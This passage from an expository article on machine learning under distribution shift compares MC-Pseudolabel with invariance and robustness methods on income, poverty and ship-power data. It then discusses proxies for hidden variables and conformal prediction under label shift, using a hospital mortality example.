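| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
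| 2 | 1.03 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 0.07 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The squared error on the source rises from 0.5 with the original model to 1 with the final model. If X₂ = −Y + ε₂ in the target, however, the original model's squared error rises to 3.5, while the final model's is still 1. To choose the final model, the analyst had to know that the link between Y and X₂ might change, or have data from environments in which it did.

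The earlier proof that correction loops must stop doesn't apply here, because the source error can rise. Wu and colleagues prove convergence for this kind of function only when the data are jointly normal. If the class contains y itself, the pseudolabels reproduce the outcomes, the gap never shrinks, and the algorithm returns the original model.

### Tests on incomes, poverty and ships

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on three datasets. The first contains the incomes of Californians in four occupations with similar average incomes but different correlations between income and working hours. The correlation is 0.38 in science, 0.51 in protective services and 0.59 in education, which are the training environments, and −0.30 in the military, which is the target. The second dataset is used to predict a poverty index from satellite images of urban and rural areas, and the targets are different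 countries.

For income, the table gives the root mean squared error (lower is better). For poverty, it gives the correlation between predicted and actual values in urban or rural areas, whichever is worse (higher is better). "Source" and "target" refer to the data used to choose each method's settings.

| Method | Income, source | Income, target | Poverty, source | Poverty, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
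| Ordinary training | 0.487 | 0.452 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| IRM | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| MIP | 0.457 | 0.454 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| IB-IRM | 0.463 | 0.438 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| CLOvE | 0.455 | 0.450 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MRI | 0.458 | 0.455 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| REX | 0.466 | 0.458 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Fishr | 0.458 | 0.450 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| IDGM | 1.843 | 1.843 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Group DRO | 0.481 | 0.433 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
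| MC-Pseudolabel | 0.428 | 0.411 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The seven methods from IRM to Fishr also look for invariant predictors, mostly by balancing several training objectives. IDGM tries to align the environments, and Group DRO minimises the error in the worst one. The "source" columns are the relevant ones for unknown targets, because nobody can choose settings using target data that isn't available yet.

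On income, MC-Pseudolabel beat ordinary training by 0.059, and each method's score had a standard error of about 0.009. A model trained on military incomes reached 0.332, so MC-Pseudolabel closed about 38% of the gap between ordinary training and that model. On poverty, it beat ordinary training by only 0.02, with standard errors of 0.06, which is weak evidence of any improvement. A model trained on the target reached 0.71.

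The third dataset covers the power a merchant ship uses, in megawatts, and the shift comes from differences in time and wind speed. It has only one training environment, so the algorithm used the function based on large errors. The algorithm's error was 1.61, compared with 1.92 for ordinary training and 1.18 for a model trained on the target. Five other methods (CVaR, JTT, Tilted-ERM, χ²-DRO and C-Mixup) had errors between 1.69 and 1.75. With standard errors of around 0.2, these differences don't establish a ranking.

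Across settings on the ship data, MC-Pseudolabel's source error explained 96% of the variation in its target error, compared with 50% for ordinary training. If this held more widely, analysts could safely choose settings using source data alone. In a separate simulation, an input's coefficient on the outcome was 1.25 and 0.75 in the two training environments and −1 in the target. MC-Pseudolabel did about as well as its rivals at their best settings, which could be found only by checking the target.

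The algorithm can succeed outside the range of its training environments if it learns to ignore an unstable input. But the income data and the simulation both contain the kind of instability the algorithm is designed to find, and some of it is already visible in the training environments. The paper's theory and experiments also cover only numerical outcomes, so the evidence does not extend directly to death rates.

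### Keeping an unstable input

Removing unstable inputs can discard useful information about a hidden variable. In an experiment by Reddy and colleagues, the outcome rises with the input within every environment, but an ordinary regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. IRM, REX and Group DRO produced similar errors. Adding summaries of each environment's inputs, such as their mean and spread, corrected the direction, and adding a *proxy*, an input that carries information about the hidden variable, improved predictions further.

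A proxy would help in the frailty example too. Suppose that at both hospitals, 90% of frail old patients and 10% of other old patients come from nursing homes. Among old patients at the source, 83% of those from nursing homes and 43% of the rest die. Applying these rates to the target, where 74% of old patients come from nursing homes, gives an overall death rate of 0.54 and reduces the error from 0.14 to 0.05. A strict search for invariance would reject nursing-home residence as an input, because the death rate among old patients from nursing homes is 83% at the source but 89% in the target.

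Reddy and colleagues use hidden variables to explain why ordinary training on pooled data often rivals specialised methods. They cite a benchmark by Nastl and Hardt in which, across 16 datasets, models using all available inputs did better than models using only causes of the outcome, on both familiar and new populations. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* also tries to make up for missing variables by encoding records with a language model and adding information about each population. It tests 7,650 pairs of source and target, far more than the three datasets Wu and colleagues use, but its method adapts to a particular target.

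### Wider answers, or new outcomes

Prediction sets can handle label shift, even though calibrated predictions can't. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) lets the threshold for including an outcome depend on both the outcome and the inputs. The method fits one quantile regression, and its coverage error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records. It protects against a shift only if the class of functions used in the regression contains the joint density ratio.

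In the epidemic example, a hospital could report "ill" for every old patient, "healthy" for a random quarter of the young and "ill or healthy" for the other young patients. These sets contain the right answer for 90% of the ill and 90% of the healthy, so their coverage is 90% regardless of how many people fall ill. However, the answer is uninformative for three quarters of young patients.

*Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses data from several sources to protect coverage in the source where it is lowest. In simulations where each source had its own relation between inputs and outcomes, the method kept this worst-case coverage close to its goal. As the differences between sources grew, intervals calibrated on one source lost coverage, while the method's intervals widened, approaching the width of those from a simpler way of combining the sources.

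A source hospital could also publish a summary of the inputs and let each target refit the predictions with its own outcomes. *Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (2026) calculates how well this can work for a summary Z and a group whose membership is g(X) = 1 or 0. If each target has the same inputs as the source but any relation between inputs and outcomes, and the refitted model predicts the average outcome for each value of Z, its largest possible multicalibration error for the group is

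E[Var(g(X) | Z)].

This error weights the group by its size. If the summary leaves out age, the largest error for old patients is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which occurs when every old patient has the outcome and no young patient does. If the summary records who is old, the error is zero, but users must then collect enough outcomes from every target to refit the model.
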